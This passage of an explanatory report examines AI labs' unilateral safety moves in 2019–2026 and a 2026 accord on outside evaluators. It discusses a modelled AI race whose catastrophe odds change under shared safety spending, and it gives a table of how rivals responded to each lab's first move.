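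Amodei's example may still have spread to other companies through the government, as DuPont's did with CFCs. CNBC reports that Donald Trump supported the idea of outside evaluators, and the accord extended a weaker form of it to companies that had made no promises on 12 September. But Trump rejected a slowdown, so the accord adopted only the part of Amodei's plan that did not require one.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies its model of an AI race to the accord and finds that it would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up. Audits could make the work safer at a given speed. In the paper's more dangerous case, three racing companies face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If all three had to use a quarter of their computing power for safety, the chance would fall to 53.6 per cent. A common limit on capability research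 that suited all three would lower it to 4.1 per cent. These figures describe an invented scenario, but they show why matching a rival's safety spending differs from matching its speed.

The model also predicts that when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit. This roughly fits what happened in September 2026, but the companies in the model already know the danger, so the model can't show whether a real pause would have taught rivals anything.

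The signers have yet to meet most of their commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met with the six companies on 3 December. SpaceX took the place of xAI, which it now owns. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Anthropic and OpenAI already have named evaluators at work. It is not yet clear whether Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX will give their auditors access similar to METR's, or only what the accord requires.

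By November, Amodei was relying less on setting an example. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed what Anthropic had done voluntarily towards them. A law would bind companies that had not followed any example, and Felstead points out that it would also remove most of the competition-law problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring.

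The table lists what each first move cost and what rivals did afterwards. Where rivals did the same, the last column gives the most likely reason besides learning about the danger from the first company.

| First move | Cost to the first company | What rivals did | What rivals copied or bore | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI holds back GPT-2, 2019 | Criticism, little money | Two graduates released a copy after six months | Nothing | Does not apply |
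| Anthropic delays Claude, 2022 | Perhaps the first famous chatbot | Hurried after ChatGPT | Nothing | Does not apply |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 | Little at first | OpenAI followed in 3 months, Google DeepMind in 8 | A document | Governments' requests, competition for staff |
| Anthropic's biological safeguards, May 2025 | Computing power, some blocked requests | OpenAI did the same 8 weeks later | A cost | Similar results in its own tests |
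| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause alone, February 2026 | Some credibility | OpenAI had loosened its policy 10 months earlier | An exception for competition | Fear of losing ground |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, April 2026 | Some sales, offset by publicity | OpenAI restricted Astra about 5 months later, then Google restricted Argon | A cost | Tests of their own models |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Up to two weeks of progress | Anthropic paused some training at about the same time | A cost | Its own break-ins |
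| OpenAI pauses again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A planned product | No known pause in response | Nothing | Does not apply |
| Anthropic promises evaluators, September 2026 | Secrecy, staff time | OpenAI promised the same that day and gave narrower access after 65 days | A promise and part of the cost | The accord, political pressure |
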